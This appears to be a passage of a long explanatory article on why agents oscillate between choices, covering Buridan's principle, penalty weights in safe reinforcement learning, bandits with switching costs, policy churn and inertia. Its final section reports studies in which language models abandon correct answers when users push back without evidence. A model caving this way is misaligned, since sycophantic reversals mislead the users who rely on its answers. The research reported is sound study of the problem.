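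### Can an agent always decide in time?

An unstable balance usually resolves quickly, but this isn't guaranteed. The classic example is Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) argues that this can really happen, because no mechanism can be sure of making a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on an input with a continuous range of values.

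The argument assumes that the donkey can start at any point between the bales and that its position at any later time depends continuously on where it started, so a tiny change in the starting point can't make the later position jump. A donkey that starts at either bale is still at that bale when a given deadline arrives. As the starting point moves from the left bale to the right, the position at the deadline must therefore pass through every point in between. So for any deadline, some starting points leave the donkey between the bales.

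In the alley with food and water, the risk of long indecision can be very small. If the rat's speed equals the net pull, its distance from the middle grows about 7.4-fold in each unit of time. A rat that starts 1 unit from the middle reaches an end after 0.8 units of time, one that starts a thousandth of a unit away needs 4.3, and one that starts a millionth away needs 7.7. There is no upper limit on how long the rat can take, but only about 1 starting point in 22,000 leaves it undecided after 5 units of time.

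A tie-breaking rule such as "if you can't decide, go left" doesn't help, because the agent then has to decide whether it is undecided, and that decision also depends on a continuous input. Noise makes it practically impossible to starve a donkey on purpose, but it doesn't solve the problem either, because it is as likely to push a donkey into indecision as out of it. According to Lamport, an agent can escape by taking as long as it needs, by allowing a mixture of the options (half chocolate, half vanilla), or by fixing the decision in advance.

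Computer engineers ran into this problem in circuits that check whether another device has sent a signal. If 0 volts means no and 5 volts means yes, a circuit that reads the signal while it is changing may get 2.5 volts and pass that on. Engineers dealt with this by allowing the circuit a little more time, since the chance that a well-designed circuit still has not settled on either value falls exponentially with time.

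The principle depends on continuity, which Lamport defends as a normal assumption in physics but does not prove for every quantum system. It also matters less once a computer has stored its inputs as digits. A program can compare two stored scores and take the first if they are equal, so a chatbot won't get stuck between two answers. But breaking ties quickly does not prevent wavering, because the next comparison may come out the other way. In Lamport's example, a driver who can't decide whether to cross ahead of a train may waver like this, switching between the brake and the accelerator several times.

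### Penalty weights that swing

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn rewards. The program's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. In "safe" reinforcement learning, the program should also keep a measure of unsafe behavior below a limit. For example, a robot might earn points for reaching targets but have to keep its collisions to 25 per run.

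A common method subtracts the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a penalty weight (mathematicians call it a Lagrange multiplier), and adjusts the weight during training:

new weight = old weight + K × (cost − limit), but never below zero

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight as a learned value that rises while the robot is over its budget and can fall when the robot is under it.

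Suppose the robot starts with 45 collisions per run. The weight rises and the robot gets more careful. The weight keeps rising until collisions fall to the limit of 25. It is then at its highest, so the robot becomes even more cautious and collisions drop to perhaps 10. The weight now falls, reaching its lowest point just as collisions climb back through 25. Training alternately pushes the robot towards caution and boldness, even though the reward, the cost and the limit stay the same.

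The simplest model of this cycle has two numbers. Let x be the excess cost and y the amount by which the weight is above its correct value. Too high a weight pushes the cost down, and too high a cost pushes the weight up:

new x = x − s·y

new y = y + s·x

Here s is the step size, and the solution is x = y = 0. Squaring and adding the new values makes the cross terms cancel:

(x − s·y)² + (y + s·x)² = (1 + s²)(x² + y²)

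Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + s²), which is always more than 1. With s = 1, a start at (1, 0) leads to (1, 1), (0, 2), (−2, 2) and (−4, 0). With s = 0.1, the pair takes about 63 steps to circle the solution once and finishes 37% further out. With s = 0.01, a circuit adds only 3% to the distance but takes about 628 steps, and the pair still never reaches the solution.

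*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to explain why pairs of competing neural networks are hard to train. It also shows that the order of the updates matters. If the program updates x first and uses the new x to update y, the pair keeps circling but stays within bounds, and the average of its positions converges to the solution. If the program updates both at the same time, the average doesn't converge.

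### Damping the weight

The weight causes trouble because it depends only on accumulated violations. A proportional term makes it respond to the current violation too, so the robot faces a weight of y + p·x. This total starts to fall once the excess cost is shrinking fast enough, so it no longer peaks just when the robot reaches the limit. In the model, the update for x becomes x − s(y + p·x). With s = 0.1, the results are as follows.

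| Strength p of the proportional term | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Circles outwards, 0.5% further each step |
| 1 | Circles inwards, about 5% closer each step |
| 2 | Stops circling and ends up closing in by 10% a step |
| 10 | No circling, but closes in by only 1% a step |
| 25 | Jumps from side to side, about 50% further each time |

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that much of this pattern is general. Near a well-behaved solution, oscillation disappears once the proportional term is strong enough, but a very strong term can slow convergence. They also show that, when a constraint must hold exactly, the method produces the same steps as an older one that penalizes the square of the violation. In the model, this follows because the slope of p·x²/2 is p·x. When the constraint is only an upper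 limit, the steps differ, but the two methods can settle at the same solutions. Designers still have to tune the proportional term because its right strength depends on the solution, which nobody knows beforehand.

The proportional term came to reinforcement learning from control engineering. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots head for goals among randomly placed hazards. With the ordinary weight, costs oscillated or overshot in most of the tasks. Raising K could remove the oscillation, but the weight then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high over a wide range of K. A further term, which responds to rising costs before they reach the limit, prevented overshoot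 in one of the harder tasks.

Later results are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this method and the ordinary one, even after a lot of tuning. *LOCU* (2026) tested it with several constraints at once and found fairly stable behaviour only in a narrow range of K.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods in eight combinations of task and learning algorithm. The version with the extra terms broke the limit less often in seven of them, but usually not by much. In a racing-car task, for example, it reduced the violation rate during training from 81% to 72%, while the paper's own method reduced it to 47%. That method estimates disturbances to the cost and corrects for them. It also starts with a limit near the robot's current cost and gradually tightens it.

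In a separate test on the same task, the full method had a violation rate of 33%, compared with 65% without the gradual tightening. Much of the improvement therefore came from not demanding full safety at the start, which changes the target rather than the damping. A 33% violation rate is still high if the collisions are real.

### Ranking the objectives

A steady weight still holds the robot at a limit that somebody chose. The designer could instead rank the objectives, so that the agent compares its options on the first and uses the second only to break ties. A strict ranking leaves no balance point for the agent to circle. Asimov's robot had ranked laws, but their strengths varied, so a weak command could balance a strong instinct for self-preservation. If obedience had strictly outranked self-preservation, the robot would have walked to the pool and perhaps been destroyed. Miller's rat,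 with safety ranked first, would go hungry because it would stay at least 4.7 units from the food, where avoidance drops to zero.

A strict order of objectives also ignores how much of one is given up for the other. Suppose one route takes an hour and has a 1-in-10,000 risk of an accident, while another takes a year and has a 1-in-10,001 risk. An agent that ranks safety first must take the slower route. Finely measured quantities almost never tie, so the second objective would hardly ever affect a decision.

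Meeting one need fully before starting on the other can work badly even when both matter equally. An animal that always eats until it is full before it drinks will switch only once. But if it starts with food and water deficits of 10 each and something interrupts it after it has eaten ten units, its squared deficits add up to 100. They would add up to 50 if it had divided its time equally between eating and drinking and lost none of it in walking.

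Designers can relax the priority order with a threshold, for example by treating any risk below 1 in 1,000 as safe enough and then choosing the fastest route. This brings back the problem of switching at a boundary, because an agent whose risk estimate hovers around 1 in 1,000 will keep changing routes unless it also has some hysteresis.

When an agent ranks two objectives, how much of the lower one it sacrifices depends on whether it can fully satisfy the higher one. If the lawyer wants five particular sentences in the product description, the assistant can include them and keep the rest as short as the manager likes. But if the lawyer wants as much legal protection as possible, the assistant can always add another disclaimer, so the manager's wish for a short text will never affect the result.

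## How do reinforcement learners behave when rewards keep changing?

The robot with the swinging penalty weight kept changing course although its task stayed the same. Many reinforcement learners also face a non-stationary reward, in which the relation between actions and rewards changes over time. When an action that used to work gives a poor result, the learner can't tell at once whether the result was bad luck or the relation has changed. How often it switches actions depends largely on how much weight it gives to a single result.

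Suppose a program orders parts for a factory from one of two suppliers and gets a quality score for each delivery. It keeps an estimate Q of each supplier's average score and moves the estimate a fraction a of the way towards each new score:

new Q = old Q + a × (score − old Q)

The fraction a is the step size. If it is 1, the estimate equals the last score, and the program behaves like the agent that used only the latest report.

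After a supplier's true average changes, each update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a on average. A larger step size therefore adapts faster, but it also lets more luck into the estimate. Each update multiplies the variance of the old estimate by (1 − a)² and adds a² times the variance of a single score. In the long run the two effects balance when

variance of Q = a/(2 − a) × variance of a single score

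| Step size a | Variance of Q, as a share of the noise | Updates to close 90% of a gap | How often the worse supplier ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1% | 114 | less than 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 22 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 4 | 27% |

(The last column assumes bell-shaped noise, a score from both suppliers every time, and true averages that differ by half the standard deviation of a single score.)

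A larger step size makes the estimate respond faster but also makes it less steady, and the right compromise depends on how fast the suppliers really change. If a supplier's true average score wanders at random, the estimate is most accurate when the step size is roughly the typical change per delivery divided by the typical noise in a score. For example, if the average typically changes by 1 point per delivery and the noise is typically 10 points, the best step size is about 0.1.

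### Following the past leader

Even a program whose estimates change slowly, because it gives every past result equal weight, can switch choices at every opportunity. Suppose the program now learns a loss between 0 and 1 for both suppliers after each order, and always buys from the supplier with the lower total loss so far.

| Order | Loss with A | Loss with B | Total for A | Total for B | Next choice |
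|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | B |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | B |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | A |

If the pattern continues, then after the first order the program always picks the supplier that is about to fail. After 101 orders it has lost at least 100. Buying only from A would have lost 50.5, and buying only from B would have lost 50. The program's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best single option in hindsight, is about 50.

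Hysteresis would solve this case. The totals never differ by more than half a point, so a program that switched only for a lead of a full point would never switch. But an opponent who knew the margin could defeat the program by giving a loss of 1 to whichever supplier the program is about to choose and 0 to the other. This works against any rule that doesn't use randomness. The program loses 1 every round, while the two suppliers' losses add up to only 1 per round, so the better supplier loses at most half the time.

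An algorithm called Hedge therefore chooses at random, picking each supplier with a probability proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is the supplier's total loss and η sets how strongly the program reacts to differences in loss. In the example, the totals always differ by half a point. With η at 0.1, the program picks the leader with a probability of 51.25%, so it loses about 51 on the hundred orders where the leader-follower lost 100. With η at 10, that probability rises to 99.3%, and the program loses about 99.

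Hedge's guarantee covers any sequence of losses fixed in advance. For two options and 100 rounds, the best learning rate η is about 0.24, and the expected regret is then at most 5.9.

Hedge is an example of regularisation. A regularised learner chooses the mix of options that minimises past losses plus a penalty for lopsided mixes, so a small lead for one option shifts the mix only slightly. If the factory can split each order between the suppliers, the program can use the mix directly instead of picking a supplier at random.

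This fixes the losses but not the frequent switching. Hedge makes a new draw for every order, so the program in the example would change supplier about 50 times in 100 orders. The Shrinking Dartboard algorithm, which Geulen, Vöcking and Winkler published in 2010, avoids most of these changes. After a loss of 0, the program keeps its supplier. After a loss of 1, it keeps its supplier with probability e^(−η) and otherwise draws again using Hedge's current probabilities. The chance of using each supplier on any given order is the same as under Hedge, so the expected loss is the same, but with η at 0.1 the program changes supplier only two or three times in 100 orders.

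### Paying for every switch

A factory usually learns only about the parts it bought. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. With full feedback, the learner also finds out how the other options would have done.

*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) shows how much harder it is to learn from bandit feedback when each switch between actions adds one unit of loss. The table gives the lowest regret a learner can guarantee over T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

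| | Free switching | Each switch costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full feedback | √T | √T |
| Bandit feedback | √T | T^(2/3) |

For a million orders, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The rate rises only when bandit feedback and the switching cost are combined, because the program then incurs the switching cost each time it switches to another option to learn about it.

To prove this, Dekel and colleagues constructed losses that give the program almost no information about which supplier is better unless it switches between them. Both suppliers' losses rise and fall together at random, but one supplier's losses are always slightly lower. The program receives only one loss at a time, so a low loss could come from the better supplier or from a random drop in both.

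*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) describes the resulting dilemma for an easier version, in which losses have no fixed limit. With a million orders, the gap between the suppliers would be on the order of 0.01. Finding the better supplier takes on the order of 10,000 switches, which cost 10,000. A program that switches much less often can't identify the better supplier and loses about 0.01 on each order, or about 10,000 in total.

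Keeping the losses between 0 and 1 was harder. If the shared swings were independent from one order to the next, they would average out, and the program could try each supplier for a long time and compare the averages after a single switch. If the swings formed an ordinary random walk, they would eventually leave the range. Dekel and colleagues instead set each round's level by adding a little noise to the level of an earlier round. To find that earlier round, they write the current round's number in binary and change its last 1 to 0, so round 180 builds on round 176. Over a million rounds, each level contains at most 20 pieces of noise, and a switch gives the program at most 20 useful comparisons.

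The program can come close to the limit by dividing the orders into blocks of length B and keeping one supplier throughout each block. It treats each block as one round with a loss of up to B, so its regret is about B × √(T/B), or √(TB). It switches at most T/B times. Regret and the switching cost are equal when B is T^(1/3). For a million orders, that means blocks of 100 and at most 10,000 switches. If a switch costs eight times as much, the blocks should be four times as long, and the total cost doubles.

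Dekel and colleagues also prove a trade-off between regret and switching that holds whatever the penalty for a switch. If a learner guarantees a regret of T^α before switching penalties, some sequence of losses will force it to make about T^(2 − 2α) switches.

| Guaranteed regret over a million rounds | Switches that some sequence can force |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (√T) | about 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 (T^(2/3)) | about 10,000 |
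| 31,600 (T^(3/4)) | about 1,000 |

A learner with bandit feedback that achieves the lowest possible regret can switch actions in a large share of rounds. Reducing the switching requires accepting a weaker regret guarantee.

Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proves that the best possible rate is lower than that of blocks by a factor of about (log T)^(2/3). Gan's method also uses blocks, but it switches up to four times inside each one, at random moments. It gives the most weight to results just before and just after a switch, because swings that affect both options have had little time to blur the comparison. It also makes occasional short detours to a newly drawn option, which are more likely after a large loss. For two options and a million rounds, the factor is about 5.6, but the formula leaves out constants that could outweigh it.

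These rates are for the worst case. If each supplier's losses vary independently around a fixed average, the program can find the better one with far fewer switches.

### Forgetting on a schedule

The switching-cost results compare the learner with the best single option. This is a weak standard when rewards change, because the best supplier in spring may be the worst in autumn. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) instead compares the learner with an oracle that picks the best option in every round. Its model has no switching cost, but the average rewards can change.

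They limit these changes with a variation budget V. In each round, take the largest change in any option's average reward, and add these up over all rounds. A budget of 1 allows one supplier's average to fall from 1 to 0 once, or to move up or down by 0.1 ten times. With K options, the lowest regret that a learner can guarantee is of the order

(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

Their learner reaches this rate, apart from a small factor that depends on K. It runs Exp3, a version of Hedge for bandit feedback, and restarts it from scratch at regular intervals. Exp3 divides each reward by the probability of making that choice, so when the program picks a supplier it had a 10% chance of picking, it multiplies the reward by ten. This makes up for the rounds in which the program learned nothing about that supplier.

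The best interval Δ between restarts balances two losses. Each interval costs about √Δ in learning, so all of them together cost about T/√Δ. Old information also misleads the program, at a cost of about V × Δ. The two are equal when

Δ = (T/V)^(2/3)

With a million orders and a budget of 1, the program should erase everything it has learned roughly every 10,000 orders. With a budget of 8, it should do this every 2,500 orders, and its regret doubles. If the budget V grows in proportion to the number of orders T, so does the regret, and the program's average result never converges to the oracle's.

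Besbes and colleagues simulated a choice between two options over up to 40,000 rounds. With a budget of 3 for the total change in rewards, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, where T is the number of rounds, close to the predicted T^0.67. When the budget grew with the square root of T, the measured exponent was 0.92, above the predicted 0.83.

Learners can also forget old results without restarting. In *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, Wei and Srivastava (2021) studied learners that choose the option with the highest plausible value. Periodic restarts, a sliding window of recent results and a gradual discounting of old ones all achieved the lowest possible growth rate of regret under a variation budget. A constant step size discounts old results in the same gradual way.

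A program can follow both the advice to stay for 100 orders and the advice to forget after 10,000, since it can keep its supplier for a block and discard old records much later. But if switches cost money and the suppliers also change, learning within each interval becomes more expensive, so the program should wait longer before forgetting. The same calculation then gives an interval of (T/V)^(3/4), or about 31,600 orders instead of 10,000.

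### Waiting for evidence of a change

A fixed schedule requires someone to guess V beforehand, and it makes the program throw away good information even when nothing has changed. The program could instead commit to keeping its record until a statistical test indicates a change.

Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, add a test for changes in reward to an ordinary learner. The test splits an option's reward history at every possible point and compares the average reward before and after each split. If a difference is too large to be luck, the learner restarts.

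The method also needs forced exploration, because a good learner soon stops using the worse supplier and would never detect an improvement in it. With two suppliers and an exploration rate of 10%, the program has to order once from each supplier in every 20 orders and can choose freely for the other 18.

In experiments on nine kinds of bandit problem, the method consistently did better than earlier ones, including some that were given advance information about how much the rewards would change. Its theoretical guarantee covers only changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart for the test to collect evidence in between. The number of observations needed to detect a change grows with the inverse square of its size, so a change half as large takes about four times as many. The guarantee doesn't cover a supplier that alternates quickly between good and bad deliveries.

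An earlier method called MASTER was meant to adapt any suitable learner in a similar way. According to Gerogiannis and colleagues, other researchers have since found an error that invalidates MASTER's published proof, and the method's alarm thresholds are too high for it to detect changes within a practical number of rounds.

Most guarantees for learners that restart when they detect a change assume that changes are detectable. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) drops that assumption and studies how much missed changes hurt performance, though in a simpler setting where the learner doesn't choose which feedback it gets.

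Forced exploration is sometimes unnecessary. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) studies a controller that adjusts itself to a machine. When the controller is well tuned, only unavoidable noise remains in the machine's output, so the controller can detect a change in the machine during normal operation by checking for extra variation. It can't detect changes that don't affect the output, just as a factory wouldn't notice an improvement in a supplier it doesn't use.

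### Why a policy can flip when the reward is steady

A learner can also switch endlessly between actions when the rewards never change. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value. When two estimates are almost equal, a tiny update can reverse the choice, as it did for the agent whose belief alternated between 0.49 and 0.51.

A program that stores a separate value for every action in every situation changes only one value at a time. Most modern learners instead calculate all their values from shared, adjustable parameters, so one update can change how they rank actions in situations they haven't visited recently.

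Each setting of the parameters implies a greedy policy, and all the settings that imply the same policy form a region. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis described these "greedy regions" in their 1996 book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*. Together, the regions form a greedy partition of the space of possible settings. Even a small update changes the policy if it crosses a border between regions. The learner can cycle between two policies, a behavior called policy oscillation, if the values it learns under each one put it in the other's region.

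Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. A program chooses between a left and a right route, each with two stops. The total reward is always 0 on the left and 2 on the right. With only two parameters for the four stops, the program gives the first stop on the left the same value as the second on the right, and the second on the left the same value as the first on the right.

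While the program goes left, it correctly learns that the reward still to come is 0 at the first stop and 1 at the second. Because of the shared parameters, this also gives the first stop on the right a value of 1, so the program switches to the right. There it learns that the reward still to come is 2 at the first stop and 3 at the second. The first stop on the left now has a value of 3, so the program goes back to the left.

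| Current route | Value of the first stop on the left | Value of the first stop on the right | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Right | 3 | 2 | Left |

The program always has exact values for the stops it visits, but it also needs values for the stops it doesn't visit to compare the routes, and those values contain the errors.

Young and Sutton also rearranged the rewards along each route without changing the totals. In one arrangement, the program kept whichever route it started with. In another, it always settled on the left route and earned 0 per run, less than the average of 1 that a program earns by alternating between the routes.

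*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) shows that one learner can behave in several of these ways on the same task. Gopalan and Thoppe used a simplified version of DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games, on a task with two situations and two actions in each. The program's parameters could represent the correct values exactly. Three runs began from the same starting point, with a policy close to the best one. One run kept the best policy, one settled on a worse policy, and one oscillated between two worse policies.

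They explain this by following the average direction of the updates. Inside each region of the greedy partition, the updates pull the parameters towards a fixed point. If that point lies inside the region, the parameters can settle there. But at some borders between regions, the updates on each side push the parameters to the other. The parameters then slide along the border until the two pushes cancel, as the cart in sliding mode control zigzagged around its target relation.

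Shrinking the step size doesn't end this kind of oscillation. Gopalan and Thoppe use a toy case with a single parameter, where the update is negative above zero and positive otherwise. If the parameter starts at 0 and the steps are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it goes to 1, 0.5, 0.17, −0.08, 0.12, −0.05, 0.09 and −0.03. The parameter converges to zero but keeps changing sign, so if the sign decides the action, the policy keeps switching too.

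Part of the cause is that the learner's policy determines which experience it collects. Crossing a border abruptly changes the data, and therefore the direction of the updates. Gopalan and Thoppe point out that collecting data with a fixed policy would remove this jump. But the learner would then stop gathering experience with its improved policy. They also prove that a program that stores a separate value for every action in every situation still converges to the correct values, even though its data jump in the same way.

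### Policy churn

Large neural networks change their policies far more often than these small examples might suggest. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changed the greedy action, the one the program rates highest, in programs learning Atari games. Each update changed that action in about 9% of situations for DoubleDQN, a version of DQN, and in about 6% for R2D2, a quite different program. DQN makes about ten million updates in training, so at these rates its preferred action in a typical situation changes about a million times.

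Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 people who work with reinforcement learners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of situations. The median answer was 1,000, but the true number is about one.

Most of these changes don't seem to improve the policy. In Pong, about 5% of the greedy actions still changed with each update late in training, when the program was arguably playing as well as possible. The actions could change without making its play worse because many choices in the game don't affect the score. By the definitions used here, this isn't thrashing, because the program had already learned the task.

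Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations for churn. Most of it remained when they trained the network on data from a fixed policy or gave it fixed learning targets. Replacing the deep network with a simple linear model reduced churn sharply. A training method that widens the gap between the best action and the rest also reduced it. They conclude that churn probably needs both noisy updates and a network in which every update can affect all situations.

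Schaul and colleagues distinguish churn from policy oscillation because oscillation arises when a program's parameters can't represent the values it needs, as with the shared parameters in Young and Sutton's example. The networks Schaul and colleagues tested were large enough to represent any relevant values reasonably well, and wider or deeper networks churned more. Gopalan and Thoppe nevertheless list these results among examples of policy oscillation. Their own program oscillated even though it could represent the correct values of the best policy. But it had only two parameters and couldn't represent every other set of values, so it doesn't refute Schaul and colleagues, who rely on the stronger assumption that the network can represent the values of any policy.

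Churn can even be useful. Learners usually take some random actions to discover better ones. When Schaul and colleagues removed the random actions after the opening phase of training, DoubleDQN still did well in many games because its changing policy made it try different things. When they instead had it act with an older copy of its network, refreshed only every 120,000 game frames, performance sometimes fell. With both changes together, performance collapsed in most games. But a copy refreshed about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so DoubleDQN needed only a small part of the churn it produced.

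### Policy inertia

A policy can also oscillate after training by choosing different actions in nearly identical situations. A trained DQN program may shake its bat up and down in Pong without affecting the score. The same behavior in a car would wear out parts and could be dangerous.

*Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt to train agents not to oscillate between actions. It adds a Policy Inertia Controller to an ordinary learner. At each step, the controller outputs the probability μ that the agent repeats its last action. Otherwise, the agent follows its normal policy.

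If μ were always 0.8, the agent would use its normal policy only once every five steps on average, which could be too slow if the car ahead brakes. The controller therefore learns to set μ based on the situation and the last action. Training alternates between improving the normal policy and the controller toward the same goal.

Chen and colleagues measured the share of steps at which the agent changed its action. In four simulated driving tasks and four Atari games, agents using their method had a considerably lower share than ordinary learners and earned about as much reward. The reduction was larger in heavy traffic than in light. In one driving run, the controller kept the car going straight when the normal policy briefly favoured a move to the right, but let it change lanes later when it needed to overtake.

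Chen and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies. Letting the agent choose how many times to repeat each action reduced switching, but the agent learned less from the same amount of experience. Subtracting 0.05 from the reward each time the agent changed its action helped on a two-way road but backfired at an intersection. They suggest that the penalty outweighed the rare rewards at the intersection and led the agent to a poor strategy.

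Their theoretical guarantees are weaker than the experiments might suggest. They prove that any normal policy can be paired with a controller so that the combination switches no more often than the policy alone and earns at least as much. A controller that always sets μ to zero already meets that condition, because it leaves the policy unchanged. They also prove that training never makes the combined policy worse, provided μ is small enough relative to each improvement in the normal policy. When they kept μ above a high minimum on the two-way road, the car switched much less but earned lower rewards.

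## How often do language models reverse their answers when challenged?

Pushback is a challenge that contradicts a chatbot's answer without offering new evidence, such as "Are you sure?". Changing the answer therefore helps only if the model finds a mistake on a second look. The cave rate is the share of right answers that a model changes to wrong ones after pushback, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it changes to right ones. A high cave rate may be a sign of sycophancy, which means giving a user's view more weight than the evidence supports.

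In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran an early test called the FlipFlop experiment. They gave ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies or judging whether a summary is consistent with its source. After each answer, a simulated user challenged the model once. If the reply neither confirmed nor changed the answer, the user asked for a final one. On average across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

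When challenged, GPT-4 changed 13% of its answers and lost 6 points of accuracy, while Claude 1.3 changed 62% and lost 35. The rate also depended on the wording of the challenge. Models changed 24% of answers when asked "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 57% when told "I don't think so, are you sure?", although neither challenge contains any evidence.

All ten models lost accuracy even though they changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones. But about 88% of its initial answers were right, so it lost about 9 percentage points by changing right answers and could gain at most 3.5 by changing wrong ones.

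Some of the changes seem to reflect a preference for one label more than reconsideration of the question. On a yes-or-no legal task, 99.8% of Llama2-7B's changes went from "yes" to "no", while 99.5% of those by Google's PaLM-bison went from "no" to "yes".

### Newer models, one challenge at a time

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested four newer models on 200 maths and reasoning questions. They challenged each answer with "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another. Their counts give these rates:

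| Model | Challenge | Cave rate | Correction rate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Are you sure?" | 7% | 14% | 65.5% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "You are wrong!" | 71% | 16% | 65.5% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | "Are you sure?" | 54% | 9% | 66.5% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | "You are wrong!" | 23% | 16% | 66.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | "Are you sure?" | 1% | 23% | 84.5% | 87% |
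| Gemini 3 Pro | "You are wrong!" | 8% | 35% | 84.5% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Are you sure?" | 8% | 9% | 36.5% | 39.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | "You are wrong!" | 19% | 14% | 36.5% | 38.5% |

The ranking of the models depended on the challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much steadier than GPT-5.2 under the first challenge but less steady under the second. Some of the rates are also rough because they are based on few answers. Gemini 3 Pro's correction rates, for example, are based on only the 31 questions it got wrong.

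The benchmark's overall score doesn't distinguish caving from correcting, because it gives one point both when a right answer turns wrong and when a wrong answer turns right. After rescaling, the score is the average of the accuracies before and after the challenge.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even steadier on easier questions. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models 2,511 maths word problems and followed each answer with one of three requests to reconsider. The mildest was "Are you sure?" and the most leading suggested a specific wrong answer, usually 36. Claude solved 98% of the problems and kept at least 98% of its right answers after each type of request.

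When challenged, GPT-4o kept over 99% of its right answers, but it also kept more than 70% of its wrong ones and corrected few. This looks more like a general tendency to keep answers than an ability to tell right ones from wrong. A smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite problem, correcting 62 to 70% of its wrong answers but abandoning 31 to 43% of its right ones. Since 95% of its initial answers were right, it lost far more right answers than it gained.

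Lachenmaier and colleagues also used 2,600 problems that can't be solved, for example because a number is missing. On these, Claude was much more likely to adopt the user's suggestion. When the user suggested 36, it gave that answer 1,127 times. GPT-4o was no more likely to answer 36 after the suggestion than after the other two requests.

A model that switches from answer A to answer B when challenged may also switch from B to A. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, tested this by inserting a made-up earlier answer into the conversation as if the model had written it. A user then objected and argued for a different option. The researchers did this for every ordered pair of options, so they tested each pair in both directions.

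The study's sycophancy index is high only if the model follows the user in both directions. Such a model could oscillate for as long as the user alternated between the two objections. Newer OpenAI models, and those set to reason for longer, generally scored lower. On a question about a ball rolling down a ramp, GPT-4.1-nano ended up choosing the three options about equally often, while GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting chose the best answer every time. But the study used only two physics questions, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

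### Several challenges in a row

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave ten models medical questions followed by four increasingly forceful objections, from mild confusion to open doubt about the AI's credibility. They presented the study, *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, at a workshop of the computational linguistics conference EACL.

On 897 cases that asked for a diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up its first answer 56% of the time after one objection and 84% of the time by the fourth. After four objections, GPT-5 had given up its first answer 17% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 6%. The models did worse on yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, where even the steadiest, Gemini 3 Pro, gave up half its answers. GPT-5 gave up 88% of its right answers on these questions but only 68% of its wrong ones, the reverse of the pattern in the FlipFlop experiment.

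Some of these objections went beyond disagreement and included an anecdote or a medical misconception, which a model has to consider before rejecting it. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, wrote the objections and judged whether each answer had changed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged some of the cases, it found fewer changes in every model. The comparison between companies is also uneven, because the researchers capped the Claude models' replies at 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and left the other companies' models at their default limits.

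In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the user suggests new answers instead of objecting to the model's current one. Each conversation starts with a medical question and two options, one right and one wrong. If the model picks the right one, the user proposes another wrong option and asks the model to either keep its answer or switch. This continues until the model switches or the options run out.

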